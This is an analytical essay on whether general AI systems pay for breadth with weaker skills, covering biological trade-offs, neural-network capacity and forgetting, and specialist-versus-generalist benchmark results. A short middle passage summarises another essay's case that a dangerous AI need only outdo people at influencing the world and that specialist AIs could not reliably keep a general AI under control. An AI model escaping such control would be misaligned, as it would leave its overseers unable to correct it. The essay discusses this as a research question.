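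These examples show that more of an ability is not always better, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A computer can store every detail of an event without having to recall them at an unhelpful moment, provided it chooses well which memories to use.

Marco Del Giudice and Bernard Crespi (2018) looked for trade-offs that any goal-directed system would face, including an artificial one. They compared systems on four properties: how well they perform, how few resources they use, how well they withstand damage and disturbance, and how easily they adapt to new circumstances. Improving one of these often makes another worse. For instance, spare parts protect a system against damage, but maintaining them uses resources.

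The trade-off between speed and accuracy is a good example because one can calculate it. Suppose someone estimates what share of the balls in a huge barrel are red by drawing balls at random. Halving the typical error takes four times as many balls, and no amount of intelligence removes this trade-off. But a machine that faces the same trade-off can still be both faster and more accurate than a person. If the person draws 100 balls a minute and the machine draws a million, the machine's typical error after a hundredth of a minute is a tenth of the person's after a full minute.

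### The chimpanzee that beat the students

One of the most famous apparent trade-offs is between human language and chimpanzee memory. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, then turned into white squares, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had hidden. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, he got the order right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students. Matsuzawa has suggested that human ancestors lost this kind of memory as they developed language.

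However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people a lot of practice at the task, and their accuracy reached Ayumu's level. Another study soon found much the same. Two people are a small sample, and Ayumu may still have learned more easily than they did. But the experiments no longer give a good reason to think humans lost the ability.

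### Abilities that rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and a century of testing has confirmed it. Psychologists call these positive correlations the positive manifold. If mental abilities mostly competed with one another, the correlations would tend to be negative.

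In 2017, Judith Burkart and two colleagues reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in non-human animals. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with it, since individuals who did well on one task tended to do well on others. But they were cautious about calling this general intelligence, because an animal might do well on many tests for a simpler reason, such as being less afraid of the equipment.

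The "organic lunches" essay cites the correlations between human abilities as evidence against Hoel, who compared abilities to sliders, where raising one usually lowers others. Hoel thinks savants, who have an extraordinary talent in one area and often severe difficulties in others, show that great talent reduces other abilities. The essay replies that some savants function well in general, which should not be possible if the talent necessarily reduced their other abilities.

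This is good evidence against the idea that most mental abilities conflict strongly, but the example of houses and cars applies here too. Differences in health, education and genes may raise or lower many abilities at once. Each person could still face trade-offs within their own overall budget. The correlations might also exist because a single underlying capacity supports all the abilities, or because the abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history.

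### Why evolution leaves room for improvement

Perhaps evolution has had so much time that any easy improvement to the brain would already exist. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to test this idea in 2009, in a discussion of drugs and other methods for enhancing people. They suggest asking why, if a change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer:

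- The trade-offs have changed. A brain that used more energy might have starved its owner 50,000 years ago, but many people can now eat as much as they like.
- Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people value. Someone might want to be better at mathematics even if it did nothing for the number of their children.
- Evolution could not make the change. It has no access to some materials, and it works by small steps that each have to survive, so it can get stuck with a poor design.

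If none of these answers fits, the proposed change probably has a hidden drawback. For example, we should be suspicious of a pill that improved memory by adjusting a single brain chemical and needed no extra energy, because evolution could easily have made the same adjustment.

By this test, AI has plenty of room to improve on what evolution produced, because engineers use materials that evolution never had, can start again with a new design, and choose the goal. This removes one reason to think that human ability is close to the maximum. It doesn't show that engineers will succeed, because evolution may have produced solutions that they haven't found, such as a brain that runs on 20 watts.

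### The argument of the "organic lunches" essay

The essay responds to Kelly and Hoel with similar reasoning. It first concedes that no mind can solve every problem, that an AI's growth may not be exponential, and that a computer may be less efficient than a brain at thinking in exactly the way humans do. But it argues that a dangerous AI would only have to be better than people at the skills needed to predict and influence the world.

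The essay then reverses Hoel's principle, as one of Hoel's readers did, and argues that a machine could give up abilities that people needed only in the environment where they evolved. Its fullest example is social life. People evolved in groups where survival and reproduction depended heavily on others, so being likeable was sometimes more useful than being right.

The essay suggests, as that reader does, that a machine might avoid some trade-offs by reshaping itself for each task, whereas people can't switch off their memory for an hour if it hinders their creativity. Faster hardware would also help a machine, whatever the balance between its abilities.

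The essay's most original argument answers Hoel's example of the impossible organism by treating human civilisation as a reasonable approximation of one. A tardigrade can survive disasters that would kill any person, but people can clear an area of tardigrades if they want to. Civilisation achieves this even though its members share knowledge slowly through language and spend years learning the same things. The parts of a machine could share knowledge through much faster connections, with less duplicated learning.

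It also argues that people probably could not rely on specialist AIs to keep a general one under control. People would have to work out which specialists they needed and combine the results, and the general AI might be better at both.

I think the essay shows that the limits of human brains tell us little about the limits of machines. It is less convincing about how easily a machine could use its advantages. For example, civilisation is made up of specialists, so its success also supports the view that ability comes from dividing up work. One reader suggests in the comments that intelligence may need many complicated, partly specialised subsystems. An AI of that kind could still surpass humans, but it would take much more work to improve.

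### Which costs carry over to machines

The biological costs fall into three groups, according to where they come from:

| Source of the cost | Examples | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological material | Slow nerve signals, random firing in small neurons, the size of the birth canal | No, although chips have limits of their own |
| What evolution selected for | Saving food, social biases, the decay of unused genes | Only if people build or train machines in ways that produce something similar |
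| Being finite | Speed against accuracy, practice divided between tasks, spare parts against efficiency | Yes |

Some limits belong in more than one group. Any computer needs energy, but the human brain's energy budget reflects what our ancestors could find to eat. Insects face a trade-off between recognising many plants and choosing quickly partly because their brains are finite, but the size of the trade-off depends on how small those brains are.

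The second group can also apply to machines, though it is easy to overlook because machines did not evolve. Developers select systems that score well on tests or please users, so they might produce a model that is better at sounding right than at being right. That weakness would result from what they chose to reward, which they could change.

Only the limits that come from being finite support a general argument against a machine that does everything. Another reader of the essay gives the example of sorting. Mathematicians have proved that any program that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But the same minimum applies to a person sorting a million cards, who would need more than seven months to make that many comparisons at one per second without sleeping.

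For AI, the most important of these drawbacks is probably that practice has to be divided between tasks. We can't tell from the biological evidence how much this hinders a neural network, or whether what the network learns from one subject will make up for having less practice in another.

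## Whether training a network for one skill costs it others

Nobody can raise the same insect a thousand times on different mixtures of plants, but researchers can do the equivalent with a neural network. They can train identical copies on different tasks and measure what each skill costs the others. Learning more can make a network worse in three ways:

- The network may have too few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to store everything.
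- Two tasks may call for opposite changes to the same parameters.
- Later training may overwrite what the network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Training a network for one skill can weaken others if it has too few parameters for all of them. A network with enough parameters can still forget earlier skills or suffer from conflicts between tasks, but developers can sometimes prevent both problems by training it differently.

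### How much fits into a network

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter if they saw each fact enough times. A year later, John Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

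Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, tested what happens when the facts do not fit. They made up two phone books with 80,000 entries each, pairing a random six-letter name with a random 22-digit number, and trained a network of 12.9 million parameters to memorise them. A random digit carries about 3.32 bits of information, so

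- one number takes 22 × 3.32, or about 73 bits;
- one phone book takes 80,000 × 73, or about 5.8 million bits;
- two books with no entries in common take about 11.7 million bits.

That is only 0.9 bits for each of the 12.9 million parameters, so both books should fit if the network can use every parameter to store them. But most of the parameters were probably no use for this task. A standard network with six layers of the width that Seto and colleagues chose has about 4.7 million parameters in those layers. The other 8.2 million would mostly be a table of words that never appear in a phone book. Without them, one book needs 1.2 bits per parameter and two need 2.5, so by Allen-Zhu and Li's figure the network has room for only one.

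The results fit this estimate. When the network trained on both books to the end, its accuracy fell towards zero. It was better to train one network on both books for 20% to 40% of the time, then copy it and train each copy on one of the books for the rest. With twice as many training steps, copies that separated early memorised their books perfectly. When the two books were identical, separating the copies never helped.

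Random phone numbers are a worst case, because knowing one doesn't help you remember another. Languages share grammar, words and subject matter, so they are a more realistic test.

### Adding languages

In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook described a "curse of multilinguality". When they trained a model of the same size on 100 languages instead of 7, its average accuracy on a test of language understanding fell from about 72% to about 68%. The loss was smaller in larger models. Languages with little training text gained at first, because the model could apply what it had learned from related ones, but eventually the effect of sharing its limited capacity among more languages outweighed this benefit.

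*ATLAS* (2025) later measured how much model size and training text must grow as languages are added. It draws on 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. According to its scaling law, doubling the number of languages without losing performance requires a model about 1.18 times as large and about 1.66 times as much text in total. A model with 2 billion parameters that covers 50 languages would need about 2.36 billion to cover 100.

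The total amount of text grows 1.66-fold while the number of languages doubles, so each language gets 83% as much text as before. The extra parameters and what the model learns from other languages make up for the missing 17%.

The alternative is to train two separate models for 50 languages each. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the joint model takes 1.18 × 1.66, or 1.96, times as much computing as one of the smaller models, which is almost the same as training both. It takes up much less storage than the pair, but each answer takes 18% more computing than it would with the right smaller model. If the rule held that far, going from 7 languages to 448 would take six doublings, so a network would need 2.7 times as many parameters to cover 64 times as many languages.

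### Tasks that pull in opposite directions

A network learns by following gradients. For each example, the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes that change. The gradients of two tasks conflict when changing a parameter to reduce the error on one task would increase the error on the other.

In the simplest case, two tasks share one parameter, *w*. The error on task A is (*w* − 1)², which is zero at *w* = 1, and the error on task B is (*w* + 1)², which is zero at *w* = −1. Training on both together stops at *w* = 0, where the two gradients cancel out and the error on each task is 1.

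If the network also has a second parameter, *v*, and a signal that shows which task it is doing, it can use *w* + *v* for A and *w* − *v* for B. With *w* = 0 and *v* = 1, both errors are zero, so the tasks conflicted only because the network could not treat them differently.

Large networks usually have parameters to spare for additional skills, but it takes training to use them. Seto and colleagues sorted web text into 16 groups by subject and trained models of 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They compared a single model trained on everything with 16 copies of a common model, each specialised in one group. They estimate that, at the largest training budgets, the single model would need up to 50 times as much data to do as well as the specialised copies.

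The specialists have an advantage in this comparison because the 16 copies together have 16 times as many parameters, even though only one copy processes each text. Someone with the storage for 16 models could instead train a larger general one. The experiment is still good evidence that separating subjects helps when each answer has to come from a small network.

A network can also be limited in how much information it retains about each input, however many parameters it has. Stiles and Wornell (2026) studied this limit mathematically in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*. If a picture has 16 independent features and the network can keep only 4 bits of information about it, a specialist that uses one bit for each of four features removes 75% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about those four. A generalist that spreads the bits evenly across all 16 removes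 only 29% of the uncertainty about each feature.

If the budget rises to 64 bits, the generalist leaves less than 0.4% of the uncertainty about each feature. The specialist has almost complete information about its four features but still none about the other twelve. Stiles and Wornell proved that the specialist does better at small budgets and the generalist at large ones, provided the specialist's features matter more than average for the tasks and the tasks also depend on something it leaves out. Experiments with pictures of faces showed similar reversals.

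### Overwriting old skills

A small example shows why a network can forget a skill that it has room to keep. An old skill works whenever two parameters, *x* and *y*, add up to 2, and a new skill works when *x* is 3. The network starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. Training on the new task alone raises *x* to 3 and leaves *y* unchanged, so the sum is 4 and the old skill is lost. Both skills would have worked with *x* = 3 and *y* = −1, but training did not reach this solution because it included no examples of the old task, which would have pushed *y* down.

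Forgetting is therefore poor evidence that two skills conflict. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, first specialised language models in role-playing or medicine, then tried to restore what the models had lost. The general score in this table is an average over 13 tests of abilities such as mathematics, programming and writing:

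| | Role-playing | General score | Medicine | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| After specialising | 41.1 | 41.1 | 61.0 | 50.0 |
| After recovery | 45.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 55.9 |

To recover the general skills, Liu and colleagues had the specialised model answer both general and specialised questions. The original model then scored each word of the general answers, and a frozen copy of the specialised model scored each word of the others. Training moved the model towards whichever of the two had scored its answer.

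The role-playing model regained most of its general ability and also got better at role-playing, so it had been well below the trade-off frontier. But its score on a test of open-ended requests, which had fallen from 51.2 to 7.0, recovered only to 29.4.

The losses were also uneven. Medical training cut the score on a mathematics competition from 65.0 to 41.7 and on an instruction-following test from 84.7 to 49.0. But it slightly raised the scores on two broad tests of academic knowledge, perhaps because those tests include medical questions.

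A remedy that takes fewer resources is to mix some of the old material into the new training. In 2025 Louis Bethune and colleagues found that a model could still predict its original training text well if that text made up as little as 1% of the new data. This works only if developers still have the old material or something like it.

### Copying answers or finding them

The method of training also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

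In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by teaching a 3-billion-parameter language model to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools. When both methods had reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to the model's other abilities.

Their explanation is that a new task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They illustrated this with a small network that had to answer a picture of an even digit with any even digit. If the network already answers "4" to some of these pictures, reinforcement learning can make that answer more common. A supervised dataset might give "0" as the answer every time, which would require a much larger change. With either method, the further the network's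 answers on the new task moved from its original ones, the more it forgot. When they trained it on supervised answers chosen to require the smallest possible change, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at some problems, an effect that *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses for tasks where a program can check the answers. A model might have two strategies, one that solves 80% of problems and another that solves only the remaining 20%. At first it picks each strategy half the time, whatever the problem, so it succeeds in half of its attempts. Training then makes it pick the more successful strategy 90% of the time. Its average success rate rises to 74%, but its success rate on problems that need the other strategy falls from 50% to 10%. With ten attempts at such a problem, its chance of solving it at least once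 drops from 99.9% to 65%.

In this model of training, such losses are unavoidable if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. They need not occur if other strategies can also solve those problems, even if less well. A network could also avoid the loss by learning to recognise which strategy a problem needs, because it would no longer have to use the same mixture for every problem.

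### A blend of two models

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to keep track of changing instructions. A user might ask for bullet points, set a word limit, then withdraw the request for bullet points. Models often keep following the withdrawn instruction, which Varshney and Yadav call a relapse.

Supervised training made the model better at obeying current instructions, but it also made the model relapse more often into obeying instructions the user had withdrawn. The relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6%, even though the model could correctly list the withdrawn instructions. Varshney and Yadav then trained it on pairs of its own answers, one with a mistake and one without, to prefer the correct one. After 59 steps, the relapse rate had fallen to 9.4%. The two skills had seemed to conflict because the supervised examples contained nothing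 to discourage relapses.

The specialised model did worse on a general test of following instructions, where it lost 6.5 percentage points. Varshney and Yadav tried to undo this by blending. They set every parameter halfway between its value in the original model and its value in the specialised one, with no further training:

| | Original | Specialised | Half-and-half blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction test | 72.5% | 66.0% | 70.6% |
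| Conversations with no mistakes | 29.0% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Relapse rate (lower is better) | 13.0% | 9.4% | 15.2% |

The blend recovered 4.6 of the 6.5 points and completed the most conversations without a mistake, but its relapse rate returned to about the original level. Varshney and Yadav describe the choice between the blends as a trade-off frontier. That frontier is for one training recipe, and they note that they did not try mixing general instructions into the training, which might change the frontier.

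Most of the loss on the general test came from supervised training, as Shenfeld's results suggested it would. But the model had written many of the supervised answers itself, so keeping training answers close to a model's own style does not always protect its other skills. The training covered only 12 kinds of formatting instruction, and Varshney and Yadav warn that the loss may differ for stronger models.

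### When one skill helps another

If two tasks need similar changes to the same parameters, their gradients point in similar directions, and training on either task also helps with the other. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues tested this with computer code in 2024, using models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% compared with training on text alone. This may be because programming requires keeping track of several quantities through a series of steps, although the experiment does not prove it.

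*ATLAS* measures this more systematically for languages, scoring how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. Developers can use these scores to choose which languages to train alongside one that has little text of its own.

The sharing also affects when to specialise. Seto and colleagues found that larger models need more shared training before they are split into specialists, and that a bigger total budget calls for more shared training, though as a smaller fraction of the whole. Early in training, a model learns grammar and common words, which help with every subject, but what it later has left to learn about chemistry is of little use for law.

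### A generalist that loses nothing

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved that under ideal conditions a model can be broad without performing worse on any single task. A language model's excess loss is its error in predicting the next word, minus the error that no model could avoid. The theorem states that if a generalist has no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks, it has none on any single task, so it does each task as well as any specialist.

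The proof relies on excess loss never being negative, since no predictor can do better than the irreducible error. So if the average of several excess losses is zero, each of them must be zero.

A specialised model has no such guarantee outside its own task. For example, a model that only has to count the words in a sentence can treat true and false sentences alike. If it does, it must have some excess loss on any task that depends on the difference.

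The theorem assumes that a model with no excess loss is attainable, which depends on the network's capacity. Dalla Riva also proved that some loss is unavoidable if no network of a given kind can tell apart all the situations that the tasks distinguish. The theorem further assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it makes. It does not show that ordinary training would produce such a model, and the experiments used only tiny networks, trained on books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages.

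A generalist whose average excess loss is close to zero, but not exactly zero, can still be far behind the specialist in one field. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 tasks could mean an excess loss of 0.001 on every task, or 1 on a single task and zero on the other 999.

### Doing several tasks at once

The psychologists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have studied a trade-off that appears only when a network performs several tasks at once. Sharing internal representations between tasks helps the network learn new ones faster but makes it harder to perform them simultaneously.

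For example, someone sees a coloured word and has to read it aloud while pressing a button that matches its colour. If the person has also learned to press buttons according to the word, these tasks interfere, even though they use different information and different parts of the body. The earlier learning connects the word to the hand. Reading aloud activates the representation of the word and pressing the button activates the hand, so the word influences which button the person presses.

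A network could avoid this by keeping a separate representation of the word for each task, but it would then have to learn to recognise words more than once. Musslick and Cohen use this trade-off to explain why people can learn a huge variety of tasks but do only a few demanding ones at once.

In 2014 Cohen, Samuel Feng and others calculated that even modest overlap between tasks severely limits how many a network can perform at once, and that making the network larger hardly raises this number.

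People deal with the problem by doing one task after another. A company that runs a language model has an easier solution, because it can use one copy to translate a letter while another writes a program. Each copy has everything the model learned across tasks but does only one task at a time. The trade-off matters more for a single robot that has to talk, watch the road and steer at the same time.

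### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many blocks, called experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a small network called a router gives every expert a score. The model then runs only the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

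This design lets a general model store more without doing more computing for each answer, and it lets tasks with conflicting gradients use different experts. The model still needs enough memory for all the experts, and further training can still overwrite old skills.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only partly divided by subject. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, recorded which experts five models used for different subjects. They gave each subject an isolation score, which is 0 if it uses the experts in the same proportions as the other subjects do and 1 if it shares no experts with them. Legal questions scored between 0.53 and 0.64 in three Qwen3 models, but 0.39 in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.38 in GLM-4.6. Even the most divided model shared many of its experts between subjects. The scores are based on which experts were active, so they are weaker evidence of what each expert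 does. Wang and colleagues also stress that specialised experts are not enough to make a model good.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists partly because tasks can compete for capacity or have conflicting gradients. The use of mixtures of experts gives this argument some support, since developers would have less reason to use a router if every task could use every parameter without any drawback.

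However, the design undermines the conclusion that developers should build separate specialists. As Dalla Riva points out, a mixture-of-experts model is still one fixed function from text to predictions after training. The router receives the same text as the rest of the model and works without being given a task label. Training shapes the router and the experts together, and all of them rely on layers that every input passes through. If a user asks a question that is half law and half chemistry, the model can draw on experts for both.

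A mixture of experts is therefore still a generalist. A set of 16 separate models behind a router, like the one Seto and colleagues built, is also a generalist, although it sends each whole document to a single model and can't combine the models' knowledge. How much of a system its tasks should share can differ from one layer to the next.

### What larger networks do and do not solve

Limited capacity reduces a network's performance less as the network grows, if the tasks stay the same. The formula that Seto and colleagues fitted to their results includes a penalty for training on every subject at once, and this penalty falls as the number of parameters rises. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the losses of models with 2.7 billion. The largest current models are hundreds of times that size, so the formula is only weak evidence about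 them.

Combining two kinds of training data can hurt a small model's performance but improve a larger one's. In 2023 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found that small models trained on both speech and text did worse than separate models for each. From the trend, they predicted that the combination would start to help at around 30 billion parameters. They then trained a model of that size, and it outperformed separate speech and text models.

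But developers rarely keep the tasks the same. They usually train a larger model on broader data, which gives it more distinctions to learn. Dalla Riva notes that parameter count alone therefore can't show whether a model has enough capacity.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks forget less. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forgot less when they learned new tasks in sequence. A year later, Yun Luo and colleagues found the opposite in language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, where the larger ones, which had more ability to begin with, forgot more. Training data and method seem to matter at least as much as size.

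Some conflicts do not depend on the size of the model. If half of a model's users want short answers and half want long ones, and nothing in their requests shows which, adding parameters will not let it please everyone. It needs more information, such as a record of what each user preferred last time.

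## Whether specialist systems still beat general ones

By late 2026, specialist programs were still far ahead of general language models at chess, while general models had overtaken specialists in several fields where most of the material is text. These comparisons are harder to interpret than training experiments because finished systems differ in age, size and cost as well as breadth. A specialist built on last year's technology can lose to this year's general model even if it gained from specialising.

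### Finance

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of the time, and with small models trained for a single task. The scores are out of 100, though the measure varies by task:

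| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at everything except finding names. But BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, an earlier general model with more than three times as many parameters, by 82.2 to 76.5 on headlines and 43.4 to 36.3 on company reports. So BloombergGPT's financial training probably helped, but GPT-4 had other advantages that mattered more. Li and colleagues suggest that one was GPT-4's size.

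The small models were best at the two tasks that mainly involved sorting or labelling text, but they could be narrow. The one that found names scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements, while the same method scored 17.2 after training on text from outside finance. GPT-4 did best where the task required reasoning. On a separate set of financial calculations, it got 78% right when it worked step by step, compared with 69% for a model tuned for that test and 91% for human experts.

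### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general reasoning model o1. As OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, the company gave o1 more training on difficult programming problems. Its engineers also designed a procedure that generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and chose up to 50 to submit.

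The system scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, without the elaborate procedure. o3 scored about 396, above the gold medal threshold of around 360. During training, it had learned to check its solutions by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two programs' answers, so it no longer needed engineers to design the checks.

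The ratings of OpenAI's models on Codeforces, a programming contest website, help to separate the effect of specialising from the effect of a newer model. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673, the specialised o1-ioi 2214, and the newer general model o3 2724. Specialising therefore added 541 points, and o3, which was trained with much more computing power, scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi without being specialised.

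Specialists have since improved too. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, on solutions to contest problems. During IOI 2026, the resulting model scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same time limits as the students, whose top score was 498.3. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

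The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 solutions to a problem, submitted ten, and used their scores to write better ones. In the last round, it wrote 1,000. It ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful processors, so it could have used as many as 7,600 processor-hours over the ten-hour contest, or almost 1,300 per problem.

It is unclear how much specialising contributed to the result. With one attempt at each problem from the previous year's contest, the original Nemotron earned 45.5% of the points and the specialised version earned 59.4%. However, the specialised version had trained on solutions from GLM-5.2, a general model that earned 66.0%. The five rounds made a bigger difference than the training. A closely related version of the specialised model scored 304 out of 600 points with single attempts and 502 after five rounds. The contest result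 doesn't show what GLM-5.2 would have scored with the same procedure.

Specialising did make a small model much more useful. Ficek and colleagues also tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, which raised its score from 21.7% to 48.5%. That beat the general version of the large model, which had about 18 times as many parameters. A company that only needs a system for programming contests could save a lot of money with a small specialised model, even if the best general model scores higher.

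### Chess

General models were recently poor at chess. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested a range of them in *LLM CHESS*, and only o3 played better than the average chess.com user. Magnus Carlsen, whose own rating peaked at 2,882, put o3's at about 1,200 after a tournament between language models in August 2025, according to The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament*.

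Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, give more recent figures. They had several models play 32 games each against chess programs of different strengths, and estimated their ratings on the scale of Lichess, another chess website:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN (specialist) | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 2201 |
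| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 2071 |

Websites use different rating scales, but general models had clearly improved a great deal. They were still far behind QUEEN, a specialist model from Bhaskar and colleagues with only 4 billion parameters. With a lead of almost 500 points, QUEEN should score about 95% against Gemini. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic had by late November, so the gap may have narrowed since the test.

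QUEEN connects a small general language model to Leela, a neural network that only plays chess. The language model can then use Leela's internal analysis of a position as it explains the best move. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514.

Leela plays better on its own than QUEEN does, but it can't explain anything. QUEEN can, though not as well as a large general model. On a scale from 1 to 5, QUEEN's use of chess concepts scored 2.8, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the scoring, and may have been biased towards its own style.

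The design of language models does not prevent them from playing chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained on chess. General models are probably weaker because they have had much less practice. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, with a clear result each time, but the developers of a general model have little reason to spend much of their budget on this. The same is true of Go, which AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself.

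The size of the gap also depends on the general model chosen. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro was the best of ten general models at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. It compares this sequence with those of related proteins in many species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with what it has learned from known structures. At an international competition in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments.

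Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold's success to its focus on one scientific task. But later versions became broader without becoming less accurate. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It beat many programs designed for only one of these problems, perhaps because the same physics governs all of them.

In weather forecasting, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures in a 2023 comparison. It can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while conventional forecasts need a supercomputer. Each input describes the atmosphere with more than 200 million numbers, far more than a language model could usefully read as text.

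AlphaFold and GraphCast are good evidence that specialised systems can be extremely accurate and cheap to run, but weaker evidence that generality is a handicap. They mostly had to beat older scientific methods, rather than a general model trained on the same data with a larger budget. A language model trained mostly on text would be bad at forecasting the weather even if breadth did not reduce its accuracy.

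### Mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity

In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof writes proofs that a computer can check line by line. Experts had to translate the problems for it, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points on the new problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contest's time limits, although DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematics.

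A general model also outscored a specialised one on a medical test. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, correctly answered 86.5% of the questions on a test modelled on American licensing exams. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4 without changing the model. They chose helpful worked examples for each question and combined several of GPT-4's answers. Exam questions mostly test reading, knowledge and reasoning, so this result doesn't show that a general model would be better at interpreting scans.

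In cybersecurity, the line between specialist and general systems is less clear. The finalists in a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, built systems that found and repaired software flaws. These systems combined general language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to trigger failures. In the August 2025 final, they cost an average of about $152 per task.

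### When each kind of system wins

Specialists tend to do best when the data are not language, or when a simulation can supply unlimited practice. General models tend to do best when tasks share knowledge and methods of reasoning. Most of the comparisons fit this pattern, but programming is an important exception. A computer can test programs automatically, much as it can score chess games, yet general models still overtook the specialist o1-ioi.

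The likely reason is that programming is also useful for other tasks and worth a lot of money, so developers train general models heavily on it. Hardly anyone pays for a general model to play chess. If so, the fields where specialists win depend partly on what developers train for, and there could be fewer of them without any change in the underlying trade-off.

### Specialists made from general models

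Many specialists are now general models with additional training. o1-ioi and the contest version of Nemotron both did better than the models they came from, which partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues. The tests in the Nemotron study all involved programming, so they don't show whether the model became worse at anything else. Additional training can damage other skills, though the damage isn't always permanent.

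However, developers have reason to start with a general model, which suggests that breadth is not mainly a handicap. In a comparison by Ficek and colleagues, starting with a stronger general model helped more than a lot of extra specialised training. The small model had three rounds of training on 1.2 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The large model had one round on fewer than half as many examples and no further reinforcement learning on programming, but it still scored higher, by 50.7% to 48.5%.

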